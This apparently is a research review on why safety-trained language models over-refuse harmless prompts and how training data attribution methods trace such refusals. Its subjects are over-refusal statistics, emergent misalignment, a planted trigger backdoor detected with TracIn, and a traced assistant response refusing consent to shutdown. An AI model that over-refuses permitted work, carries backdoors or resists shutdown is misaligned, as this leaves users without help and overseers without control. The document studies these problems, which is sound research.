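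*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports the same trend in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. After training on 256 refusals that gave no reasons, the model answered 48% of the safe XSTest prompts. After 2,048, it answered only 16%. It was already answering no more than 3% of harmful prompts with the smaller set, so the extra refusals bought almost no safety. (The wording of the refusals also made a large difference.)

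These experiments vary the amount of safety data but don't compare different sets of refusals of the same size, so they can't show whether the choice of refusals matters or whether any refusals would teach the same general caution.

### A model with two weights

A toy model shows how overbroad refusals can arise even if every training example is correct. It gives each prompt a refusal score:

score = w₁ × (harmful intent) + w₂ × (the word "kill")

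Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The target score is 1 for prompts the model should refuse and 0 for prompts it should answer. Training finds the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors plus w₁² + w₂². The added term, called a ridge penalty, keeps the weights small.

Suppose the training data consists of two harmful prompts that both contain "kill." Any two weights that add up to 1 fit this data perfectly, including (1, 0), which ignores the word. But the penalty is 1 for (1, 0) and only 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), so training favors splitting the weight between the two features. With equal weights w, training minimizes 2(1 − 2w)² + 2w², which gives w = 0.4. A harmful "kill" prompt then scores 0.8, and a harmless one, such as the question about a Python process, scores 0.4, even though the training data contains no refusals of harmless prompts.

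The table shows what happens to these scores when the training data changes.

| Training data | w₁ | w₂ | Harmless "kill" prompt | Harmful "kill" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two harmful "kill" prompts | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| One of the two deleted | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 18 more of the same kind added | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| A harmless "kill" prompt added, labeled "answer" | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
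| A harmful prompt without "kill" added | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| Any number of harmless prompts without "kill" added | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Adding more refusals of the same kind raises both scores, much as in the experiments above. Deleting a refusal lowers both in proportion, so the model is no better at telling the two prompts apart. Adding a contrast example, a harmless "kill" prompt labeled "answer", cuts the harmless score from 0.40 to 0.25 and lowers the harmful score slightly. Adding a harmful prompt without the word cuts the harmless score just as much and raises the harmful score, because it trains the model to refuse harmful intent even when the word is absent.

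Ordinary harmless prompts have neither feature, so the toy model already gives them the correct score of 0 and learns nothing from them. In a real model, features overlap and no example is completely useless, but the toy model predicts that a few well-chosen harmless examples could help more than thousands of general ones.

### Refusal triggers in real training data

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction on language models in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They define a refusal trigger as what remains of a harmful training prompt after the signs of harmful intent are removed. In practice, this is a whole harmless request rather than a single word.

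To extract the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful prompt and then rewrite the prompt to keep those events and remove the harm. For example, a prompt about breaking into a locked filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents "legally and securely." If GPT-4o would not answer the rewritten prompt, they repeated the process.

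GPT-4o then paraphrased each trigger at three levels. At Level 1, it changed the words but kept every object and action. At Level 2, it could drop one of these elements, and at Level 3, any number of them. At Level 3, the filing cabinet prompt became a request to discuss how to obtain documents safely from an office.

The researchers fine-tuned two models to refuse the original harmful prompts. One was an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything. The other was Llama 2, trained on responses that began with a few words of agreement before refusing, a method meant to make refusals harder to bypass. The setting α controlled how much of the training objective came from refusals, and the rest came from helpful answers to harmless prompts. The table shows how often each model refused the triggers and their paraphrases.

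| Harmless prompt | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, α = 0.2 | Llama 3, α = 1 | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, α = 0.2 | Llama 2, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal trigger | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100% | 22.2% | 66.9% | 94.7% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 70.6% | 100% | 16.6% | 66.1% | 94.4% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 64.3% | 99.6% | 14.9% | 62.3% | 92.0% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% | 61.9% |

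Changing only the wording of the requests made almost no difference to how often the models refused, so they had learned something about the content rather than memorizing phrases. They refused less often as the content moved further from the training data. Llama 2 already refused the triggers more often than the Level 3 prompts before fine-tuning, which accounts for some of its decline. But fine-tuning with α = 0.2 still raised its refusal rate by 45 percentage points on the triggers and only 29 points at Level 3.

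The Level 3 results also show that Llama 3 learned more than an association between refusal and particular triggers. It refused 45% of the Level 3 requests with α = 0.2 and 96% when trained only on refusals, even though these requests had little left in common with the training prompts.

Xue and colleagues also compared hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token. They gave ordinary requests from a dialogue test called Koala to a Llama 2 model fine-tuned only on refusals. For each request, they found the refusal triggers with the most similar hidden states at the last token, averaging over the layers from the 15th onward. The requests that the model refused were closer to the triggers than the requests it answered.

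This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it. By the end of a prompt, a model's later layers may already represent the refusal it is about to write. If so, any two prompts the model is about to refuse could have similar representations in those layers, even if they have little else in common. Measuring similarity before the fine-tuning would avoid this problem.

### 248 examples against 22,000

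To test causation, the study kept the harmful training prompts the same and changed the harmless ones. One version of each model trained on about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca, and the other on 248 examples built from the refusal triggers. The table gives simple averages over five sets of harmless test prompts and three sets of harmful ones. The last column is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect model.

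| Model and training method | Harmless training examples | Harmless prompts refused | Attack success rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, untuned | – | 6.5% | 83.4% | 0.10 |
| Llama 3, SFT | 22,000 general | 89.6% | 0.5% | 0.10 |
| Llama 3, SFT | 248 matched | 28.5% | 4.4% | 0.67 |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | 22,000 general | 34.9% | 2.8% | 0.62 |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | 248 matched | 16.2% | 13.3% | 0.70 |
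| Qwen 2.5, untuned | – | 3.9% | 85.5% | 0.11 |
| Qwen 2.5, SFT | 22,000 general | 67.5% | 0.3% | 0.32 |
| Qwen 2.5, SFT | 248 matched | 28.5% | 3.2% | 0.68 |
| Llama 2, untuned | – | 13.8% | 48.7% | 0.37 |
| Llama 2, modified SFT | 22,000 general | 57.3% | 7.2% | 0.36 |
| Llama 2, modified SFT | 248 matched | 22.2% | 12.0% | 0.66 |

After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with general examples, Llama 3 went from answering almost everything to refusing almost everything, and its J stayed at 0.10. With the 248 matched examples, J rose to 0.67. The matched examples did better in all four comparisons, though only slightly under reinforcement learning.

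Training on the matched examples also let more attacks through. On SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 harmful requests, Llama 3's attack success rate after SFT was 1.4% with the general examples and 8.0% with the matched ones. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 8.2% and 25.3%. A developer who cares much more about preventing harmful answers than about avoiding needless refusals might reasonably prefer the general examples here.

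The two harmless sets differ in size and origin as well as in how closely they match the triggers, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of matching. In a test that comes closer, the researchers rebuilt the harmless set from the Level 2 and Level 3 paraphrases. Llama 3's refusal rate on Koala rose from 21% to 55% with Level 2 and 60% with Level 3, compared with 57% with Alpaca. So dropping as little as one element from each trigger erased nearly all of the benefit. This is surprising, because the fine-tuned models refused Level 2 prompts almost as often as the triggers themselves. The study gives only one figure for each condition, so it is hard to tell how much of this is noise.

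Some of the results don't fit the trigger explanation. After SFT with general examples, Llama 3 refused 96% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. Xue and colleagues suggest that technical words such as "inject" and "drop" are alarming in some settings and routine in others. That might explain why a model refuses database questions, but it hardly explains why one refuses arithmetic. A model that refuses arithmetic has learned something closer to refusing in general than to refusing requests like those in its training examples. The matched examples cut that rate to 1%, even though they were built from harmful prompts rather than math problems, so they must have done more than deactivate particular triggers.

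In most comparisons, the remedy also only partly reversed the rise in refusals caused by safety training. The paper describes refusals as falling below their level before safety training, but its tables show this in just 2 of 20 comparisons, with 2 ties. On the hard OR-Bench prompts, Llama 3 refused 17% before safety training and 59% after SFT with the matched examples.

The absolute rates also need caution, because Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. By their count, Llama 2 refused only 4.9% of the hard OR-Bench prompts before further training. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to judge replies to prompts from the same set and found that the same model complied with only 26%. The gap is large, though differences in how the researchers prompted the model might explain some of it.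 All the models in the trigger study are also small, with 7 or 8 billion weights.

This partly supports the first premise, that the model learned the refusal from a small, identifiable part of its training. Training on a small set of refusals made an uncensored model refuse many kinds of harmless requests, so the source is known in this case. But the researchers did not remove or replace any of those refusals, so the experiment can't show whether these particular ones mattered.

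### How learning one refusal teaches another

Chen and colleagues studied how training changes the weights. Each training example has a gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would most increase the model's error on that example. Training moves the weights the opposite way. If two examples have similar gradients, a step that helps the model learn one also helps it learn the other.

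Take a harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one. Let g_refuse be the gradient for learning to refuse it, g_help the gradient for learning to answer it, and ḡ the average gradient of the harmful examples. Define the model's preference for refusing as the log probability of a refusal minus the log probability of a helpful answer. One small training step of size η on the harmful examples changes that preference by approximately:

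η × (g_refuse · ḡ − g_help · ḡ)

Each dot product is larger when the two gradients point more nearly the same way. In Llama 2, the harmful examples' gradients aligned more with refusing the harmless lookalike than with answering it. The expression is then positive, and each step that teaches the model to refuse harmful prompts makes it more likely to refuse the harmless one too. (*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) likewise finds that models treat toxic and merely toxic-sounding prompts as highly similar throughout safety training.)

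The harmful examples' gradients also resembled one another, so their effects add up. Most of the gradients' strength lay in a few shared directions. Chen and colleagues used these directions in a correction, and its results stayed stable however many harmful prompts they used to find the directions. They take this as evidence of a stable refusal structure that does not depend on particular samples. This counts against the first premise, because if harmful examples all push the weights the same way, they are largely interchangeable, and deleting a few may change very little.

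The model may nonetheless have the information it needs to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Chen and colleagues plotted Llama 2's hidden states and found that harmful prompts and similar-looking harmless ones were separate at layer 13 of 32, then increasingly overlapped in later layers. A two-dimensional plot discards most of what is in a hidden state, so the overlap may be partly an artifact of the plot. But if the separation at layer 13 is real, the model can refuse both kinds of prompt even though its hidden states distinguish them.

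### Why a broad rule can be easier to learn

Training may not teach a model the narrower rule, even if the model can tell the prompts apart. Research on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow data leads to broader bad behavior, suggests why.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) trained models that misbehaved only on the subject of their training data. This required adding a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. They found that models that misbehaved generally had a lower loss (less error in training), were more efficient and were more robust when perturbed. In a survey registered before the results were known, experts failed to predict emergent misalignment.

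The toy model suggests why a broad solution can be more efficient. Its ridge penalty was smaller when the weight was spread over two features than when all of it was on the correct one. The broad solution's lower loss is more surprising, since a narrow rule can also fit narrow data. This is possibly because the model sometimes misjudges when a conditional rule applies, and the standard loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

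Suppose the training data consists only of harmful prompts paired with refusals. A blunt rule gives refusal a probability of 0.95 on every prompt, for a loss of −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. A careful rule checks for real harm and gives refusal a probability of 0.99 when it finds some. But it misses the harm in 2% of the prompts and gives refusal a probability of only 0.01 on those. Its average loss is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 4.6, or about 0.10, which is twice the blunt rule's loss even though the careful rule does better on 98% of the prompts.

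If half the data is instead harmless lookalike prompts paired with helpful answers, the blunt rule gives each of those answers a probability of at most 0.05, and its average loss rises to at least 1.5. The average loss of a careful rule that is equally accurate on both kinds of prompt stays at 0.10. So the same training procedure can favor either rule, depending on whether the data includes examples that raise the loss for refusing too much.

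This argument also applies when the training data is harmless. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which it gave birds obsolete 19th-century names. The model then answered questions about other subjects as if it were still the 19th century. It said there were 38 US states and cited the telegraph as a major recent invention.

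A model can fit the bird data equally well by always acting as if it is the 19th century or by doing so only when naming birds. Betley and colleagues suggest that pretraining favors the broader rule. The pretraining text includes many 19th-century writers but no one who sounds Victorian only when naming birds, so the model already has a way to represent the broader rule. The researchers describe this as speculation and offer no general method for predicting how far the behavior learned from a given dataset will spread.

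Some evidence suggests that the broad solution is hard to avoid. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for other solutions to a narrow training task. They found no strong run that stayed better aligned on other subjects while fitting the training data equally well.

But the spread has limits. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the model's hidden states before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training data. The farther a prompt was, the less the fine-tuned model misbehaved on it, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The fine-tuned behavior could not have influenced these distances, so the result avoids the weakness in the hidden-state evidence on refusal triggers. The correlation is for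 groups of up to 20 prompts, at whichever layer worked best, so predictions for individual prompts would be less accurate.

The form of the training data also matters. When Li and colleagues changed only the format, for example by rewriting medical advice as computer code, misbehavior fell by about half on average. Bianchi and colleagues had noticed a similar limit with refusals, where models trained to refuse harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, obeyed harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse those instructions.

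Researchers also disagree about whether different bad datasets cause the same internal change. Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different bad datasets converge on one representation of general misalignment. Li and colleagues found strong similarity between models trained on bad medical advice and bad financial advice (0.77 on a scale where 1 is identical), but almost none between models trained on bad medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). A shared change would make a behavior harder to trace, because it would give little information about which dataset caused it.

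### From misalignment to refusals

The arguments about gradients and loss should apply to refusals, since the training algorithm is the same. But Soligo and colleagues compared narrow and general misalignment. To show that a broad refusal rule is also easier to learn than a narrow one, researchers would need to compare those two rules.

Pretraining may instead make sensible refusals easier to learn. Human writing is full of characters who would explain how to kill a Python process but would not help with a murder, and a model may more easily learn behavior that is common in its pretraining text. But refusals in training data often don't show this good sense. They are repetitive, may begin with "As an AI language model," and sometimes decline things that most people would happily do, such as listing insults. A model might reasonably associate them with a nervous customer service agent. If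 this guess is right, better-written refusals should generalize less broadly, and the *Refuse without Refusal* experiments provide some evidence that wording matters.

Commercial training data is also more balanced than the data in most of these experiments, because developers mix refusals with large amounts of helpful data, sometimes including contrast examples. They also use reinforcement learning, which can spread refusals through rewards in ways that supervised examples don't. Li and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning. The findings on misalignment are also less settled than the reported numbers make them seem. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), response length largely explained why a few good examples at first seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately. Refusals tend to be shorter than helpful answers, so length could easily mislead studies of refusals in the same way.

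Li and colleagues' method could test how well the comparison holds. A developer would take a model before safety training, measure how far each harmless test prompt is from a new batch of refusals, and then train the model on that batch. If the model is then most likely to refuse the nearest prompts, the batch has a local effect that developers could predict and perhaps trace. If refusals rise about equally at every distance, as the refusals of grade-school math would suggest, the model has learned a general reluctance, and looking for the examples behind one bad refusal would probably be a waste of time.

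## How training data attribution works

The most direct way to learn whether a training example contributed to a refusal is to retrain the model without it and see whether the refusal becomes less likely. As Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) point out in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, this takes a separate training run for each example tested. Testing every example in a post-training set of 64,000 would take 64,000 runs, and more to allow for chance differences between runs.

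Training data attribution replaces those runs with a calculation on an already trained model. It gives every training example a score. The developer can read the highest-scoring examples, or delete them together and retrain once. The second premise, that developers can find the source of a refusal, depends on whether the examples that caused the refusal score near the top.

### Deriving the influence function

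Influence functions come from 1970s statistics. They calculate how a trained model would change if an example had slightly more weight in training, rather than being deleted.

Let θ be the model's weights, L(z, θ) its loss on training example z, and J(θ) the total loss on the training set, including any penalty. Training finds the weights θ* that minimize J. If example z counts more by a small amount ε, training instead minimizes J(θ) + εL(z, θ), and the best weights depend on ε, so we write them as θ(ε).

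At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

This holds for every small ε, so the left side doesn't change as ε changes, and its derivative with respect to ε is also zero. At ε = 0, that derivative gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of J. Solving for the change in the weights gives

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*)

Now let f(θ) be a number that measures the behavior of interest, such as the log probability of refusing a particular prompt. By the chain rule,

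influence of z on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient ∇L, with the minus sign, is the direction in which training on z moves the weights. The inverse Hessian adjusts this movement for its effect on the rest of the training data. In directions where the total loss curves steeply, a small movement makes the model much worse on other examples, so the weights barely move. Finally, ∇f converts the movement of the weights into a change in behavior.

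If z has a positive influence, giving it more weight strengthens the behavior. Each example already counts once in the total, so deleting z means setting ε to −1. The predicted change in the behavior is then minus the influence.

### What a local estimate misses

The toy model from the previous section is small enough that we can check the formula by hand. After training on two harmful "kill" prompts, its weights for harmful intent (w₁) and for the word "kill" (w₂) are both 0.4. The harmless "kill" prompt also has a refusal score of 0.4.

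Each training prompt scores 0.8 when its target is 1. The error is 0.2, and the gradient of the squared error is (−0.4, −0.4). The Hessian's diagonal entries are 6 and its other two are 4, because each prompt adds 2 to every entry and the penalty adds 2 to the diagonal. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse Hessian and reversing the sign gives (0.04, 0.04), so extra weight on one prompt raises both model weights at a rate of 0.04. The harmless prompt's score is w₂, so each training prompt's influence on it is +0.04.

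The formula therefore predicts that deleting one of the two prompts will lower the harmless score from 0.4 to 0.36. Retraining without that prompt lowers it to 0.333, so the predicted drop is only 60% of the actual drop.

The estimate is too small because it uses the Hessian of the full training set, which still includes the deleted prompt. When the two weights move together, the curvature is 10 with both prompts and 6 with one. Dividing the gradient of 0.4 by 10 gives the predicted change of 0.04, and dividing it by 6 gives the true change of 0.067. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) shows that recomputing the Hessian after the deletion makes the answer exact for squared errors. But this requires inverting a new matrix for every group of examples considered for deletion.

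The gap grows when the developer deletes more prompts. The formula adds influences together, so it predicts that deleting both prompts will lower the harmless score by 0.08, to 0.32. The score actually falls to zero, because the model has nothing left to learn refusal from. Each prompt looks unimportant because the model can learn the same thing from the other. Real refusal data may be redundant in the same way, since Chen and colleagues found that the gradients of harmful examples resemble one another.

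Attribution methods can underestimate the effects of removing training data and still be useful if they rank those effects correctly. For each of several datasets, Koh and colleagues built 1,700 groups of training examples, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the data. The predicted effects of deleting a group were usually too small, but they ranked the groups almost correctly, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. The models were logistic regressions, which, unlike neural networks, have a single best solution.

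### EK-FAC

The inverse Hessian is the hard part of the formula to compute for a language model. The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 52 billion weights it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, making it far too large to store or invert. An older method called LiSSA avoids building the matrix, but it may need thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

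Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation feasible at this size. The largest models that researchers had previously analyzed with influence functions had 300 million weights. Their method, EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), simplifies the Hessian in four steps:

1. It uses a close relative of the Hessian, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which never has negative curvature. It also adds a small constant, called damping, to the diagonal so that the matrix always has an inverse.
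2. It treats the layers of the network as independent, which splits the matrix into one block per layer.
3. It builds each block from two much smaller matrices. The gradient for a layer's weights is a product of the layer's input and the error signal at its output, and the method assumes that these two vary independently. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its full block would have 16 trillion entries. The two small matrices have 17 million between them.
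4. It corrects some of the error that this assumption introduces. The small matrices supply a set of directions in which the weights can move, and the method estimates the curvature along each direction from gradients calculated with tokens sampled from the model's own predictions. Inverting the block then only requires dividing by those curvatures plus the damping.

The developer fits the EK-FAC approximation once per model. For each behavior, the method multiplies ∇f by the inverse once. Scoring each training example then requires only its gradient and a dot product. In tests, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster.

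Computing the gradients for a whole pretraining corpus would still cost as much as pretraining itself, which Grosse and colleagues put in the millions of dollars. They sometimes used a shortlist of 10,000 texts that shared words with the response under study, though this would miss any cause that was worded differently. They also searched larger samples for many responses at once, so they had to compute each gradient only once. Post-training datasets are much smaller, so cost is less of an obstacle to tracing refusals.

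One response traced to its training data came from an assistant that did not consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million weights, the most influential texts only shared phrases with the response, such as "continue existing." In a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential texts were related to the response in meaning. The top one was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with its human crew to stay. If refusals work the same way, the training examples behind a large model's refusal may not resemble the refused prompt at all.

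Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) also reports that a small fraction of the data accounted for most of the influence, but that the influence of any one text was far too small to suggest that the model was reciting it. These results concern pretraining data. When a model learns a refusal from a few thousand post-training examples, the influence might be concentrated in fewer texts.

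### Choosing what to measure

The formula requires a behavior measure f that changes smoothly with the weights, but a refusal either happens or doesn't, so developers have to choose a substitute. Grosse and colleagues used the log probability of one complete response. The equivalent for over-refusal would be the average log probability of a refusal across a set of harmless prompts.

This measure has a serious flaw, because an example that teaches the model to refuse everything would score highly on it. So would any example that teaches the model to refuse murder requests and has a slight side effect on questions about Python. A developer who deleted the top-scoring examples could easily delete the most valuable safety data. An alternative is to subtract one log probability from another:

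f = log p(refusing harmless prompts) − log p(refusing harmful prompts)

An example has a positive influence on this difference whenever it raises the first term relative to the second. Even an example that only makes the model refuse harmful prompts less has a positive influence, so a developer should also look at the two terms separately.

The choice can reverse the ranking. Suppose the toy model trains on one harmful "kill" prompt labeled 1, for "refuse," and one harmless "kill" prompt labeled 0.5, for a hedged half-refusal, which is undesirable under the policy. Training gives w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.4, so the harmless prompt scores 0.40 and the harmful one scores 0.70. The table uses these scores in place of log probabilities.

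| Training example | Influence on harmless score | Influence on harmful score | Influence on the difference | Harmless score if deleted | Harmful score if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt, refused | +0.06 | +0.18 | −0.12 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Harmless prompt, half refused | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.02 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correct refusal ranks first by the harmless score alone. By the difference, the faulty example ranks first and the correct refusal has a negative influence. Retraining supports both rankings. Deleting the correct refusal lowers the harmless score more, but the model then no longer distinguishes between the two prompts. Deleting the faulty example lowers the harmless score less and widens the gap between the prompts from 0.30 to 0.33. The harmless score is therefore the better measure for explaining why the model refuses at all, and the difference is better for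 repairing it.

Attribution results also depend on which part of the response is measured. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions, some of which had wrong answers and others explanations taken from different questions. They then tested how well several attribution methods found each kind of corruption, using average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. When the behavior measure was the model's score for the answer, or the answer's lead over the other choices, average precision for finding wrong answers was 0.64 to 0.94. It was only 0.11 to 0.13 when the measure was the loss on the explanation. For mismatched explanations, the explanation loss worked better.

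Only a few words in a refusal distinguish it from an answer, but the log probability of the whole refusal also includes its apology, its reasons and its offer to help with something else. Training examples with similar phrasing may therefore rank highly whether or not they made the model more likely to refuse. Measuring only the first distinguishing words should reduce this problem, though it would miss refusals that begin politely or appear halfway through a response.

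### Gradients, activations and model judges

Gradient similarity leaves out the Hessian and scores each example by how closely its gradient aligns with that of the behavior. The dot products used earlier to explain how learning one refusal teaches another are an example. This method is simpler and takes less computation, but it doesn't account for how the weights adjust to one another. In the example above, the half-refusal's gradient involves only w₂, so gradient similarity gives it no influence on w₁, or on the difference between the scores, which equals −w₁. But once the half-refusal raises w₂, a smaller w₁ is enough to fit the harmful prompt, so w₁ falls, and the inverse Hessian captures this effect.

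TracIn adds up gradient similarity over several versions of the model saved during training. In the Qwen3-8B study, the researchers also planted a backdoor by adding training examples that made the model answer wrongly when a trigger appeared in a particular kind of context. Other examples contained the same trigger in harmless contexts, with correct answers. TracIn found the planted examples with an average precision of 0.87, compared with 0.22 for gradient similarity on the final model. Deleting the 10% of examples that TracIn ranked highest cut the backdoor's success rate from 80.9% to about 5% and barely changed accuracy on normal questions.

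This is the kind of evidence that would support the second premise, and the task resembles over-refusal, where a word such as "kill" should matter in one context but not another. But the researchers had planted a single, distinct cause, and the sources of an ordinary refusal are not set up that way.

Activation similarity searches for training examples whose hidden states resemble those of the response in question, without using gradients. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by much the same team, found that this simple method easily beat influence functions. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on a mixture of 20 harmful examples and 230 harmless ones, and the model then answered about 90% of harmful test prompts. Training on harmless examples alone had almost no such effect, so the 20 examples were clearly responsible.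 For a response about insider trading, the best influence-function method ranked an example about recycling paper first. Overall, it ranked a harmful example first 7.3% of the time, compared with 97.7% for activation similarity and 8% for picking at random.

The researchers gave three reasons for the failure. Approximations to the inverse Hessian are inaccurate in such large models, fine-tuning may stop before reaching a minimum, and a large change in the weights may not change behavior much. They tested LiSSA and a method called DataInf but not EK-FAC, so the result doesn't show that every version of influence functions would fail.

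The test also favored activation similarity, because the training examples responsible were about the same kind of thing as the responses they caused. The later backdoor test removed this advantage, and activation similarity wrongly flagged 21% of the examples with a harmless trigger, twice the rate for random selection. The best version of TracIn flagged 0.1%. The same weakness could be serious for over-refusal, because similarity alone does not show whether an example makes a refusal more or less likely. A training example that helpfully explains how to kill a Python process closely resembles the prompt that the model refuses, but it makes the refusal less likely.

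A developer can also have a language model score each training example, for instance on whether the response refuses something the policy allows. This requires no access to the trained model's weights, and the scoring model can output an explanation with each score. The method should work well on mistakes that are visible in the data, such as the refusal to list insults in Bianchi and colleagues' training set.

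But a judge rates an example's content, which may differ from what the model learns from it. In the original toy dataset, both harmful "kill" prompts are correctly paired with refusals. A judge would approve these examples, even though they are the only reason the model leans toward refusing the harmless prompt. Asking the judge which harmless requests resemble each refused one would help, but the judge would be guessing how the model will generalize.

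### Concept Influence

When the behavior measure is a particular response, the highest-ranked training examples often share its words rather than its meaning. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, February 2026) notes that keyword search can rival influence-based methods at tracing facts to their sources. Its method tries to avoid matches based on shared wording by tracing a direction inside the model, instead of a response, to training data.

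The direction v is a list of numbers that represents a concept in one layer's activations. It can come from a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognize the concept, or from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into more interpretable features. The behavior measure is the dot product of v with the layer's activations on a test input, which shows how strongly the input activates v. The rest of the influence formula, including the inverse Hessian, stays the same.

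Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each an equal mix of harmless examples and one kind of bad example (objectionable opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or math mistakes). They ranked the examples by their influence on an "evil" direction, retrained the model on filtered data, and had a language model rate how evil its answers were. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could make a model more evil than training on everything. With insecure code, the evil score rose from about 1 to roughly 10 out of 100.

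In one example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon, and incidentally mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech law. Ordinary influence functions attributed the answer to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence attributed it to groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

The method is no faster than the one it improves on. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds, compared with 1,161 for ordinary influence functions, and neither figure includes computing the inverse Hessian. The large speedup that the paper reports belongs to two approximations, which drop the Hessian and the gradients:

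| Method | What it calculates for each training example | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Influence | Effect of training on the example on how strongly test inputs activate v | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection Difference | How much more the training response activates v than the model's own response does | 142 seconds |
| Vector Filter | How strongly the example activates v | 57 seconds |

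Vector Filter is about 20 times as fast as the full method, but it doesn't measure whether an example would teach the model anything new. If the model already gives the training response, the example may activate v strongly and still have almost no effect. Projection Difference corrects for this by generating the model's own response to each prompt, which takes time.

Both shortcuts work well when the training data resembles the situations in which the behavior appears. On a real dataset of assistant conversations, a model trained on the 5% of examples that Vector Filter rated safest was as capable as one trained on the full dataset, and its evil score was 0.8 instead of about 2.3. The shortcuts were much less reliable when the training data was unlike the test situations. In the dataset of math mistakes, nothing in the text looks evil, and Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find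 the examples responsible. The full method did better in such cases because it estimates how training on an example would change the model.

Refusals seem a natural target for this approach because, as *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* notes, earlier research found a single direction in open models that controls them. Removing this direction suppresses refusals, and adding it produces them. But the direction is presumably active for justified refusals too, so attribution to it would find the examples that taught the model to refuse, which the developer mostly wants to keep. Finding the source of over-refusal would require a direction that distinguishes mistaken refusals from correct ones, which doesn't exist if the model represents both identically. The alternative is to subtract the influence on harmful prompts, as before.

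### Whether the estimates match retraining

Doubts about influence functions in neural networks predate their use on language models. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that influence estimates for image classifiers were fairly accurate in small, shallow networks but often wrong in deep, wide ones. Their accuracy also depended on details such as the strength of the penalty on large weights and the choice of test image.

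In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found that three causes account for most of the difference between the estimates and the results of retraining. First, a retrained network starts from random weights and may settle on a different solution, while the influence function describes only small changes to the existing one. Second, the damping keeps the estimated weights close to where they began. Third, training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so a retrained model may change just because it trained for longer. Errors in the arithmetic were at least ten times smaller in most of the networks they tested.

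Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions predict quite accurately how a finished model would change if one example counted more or less, while the model's weights and other predictions were kept close to what they were. This is useful to a developer planning a small correction to a finished model, but less useful for finding out where a refusal came from. An example that pushed the model toward refusing early in training might have little influence by the end, after thousands of others have reinforced the habit.

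In subliminal learning, a model given a preference, such as a liking for dogs, writes sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers acquires the same preference. A human reader cannot see the cause in the numbers. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tried to find the responsible data in three models with three animals each. They ranked the data by estimated influence, trained one model on the top tenth and another on the bottom tenth, and scored the difference between them. A score of 1 meant that the two models differed as much as a model trained on all the data differs from one trained on none of it.

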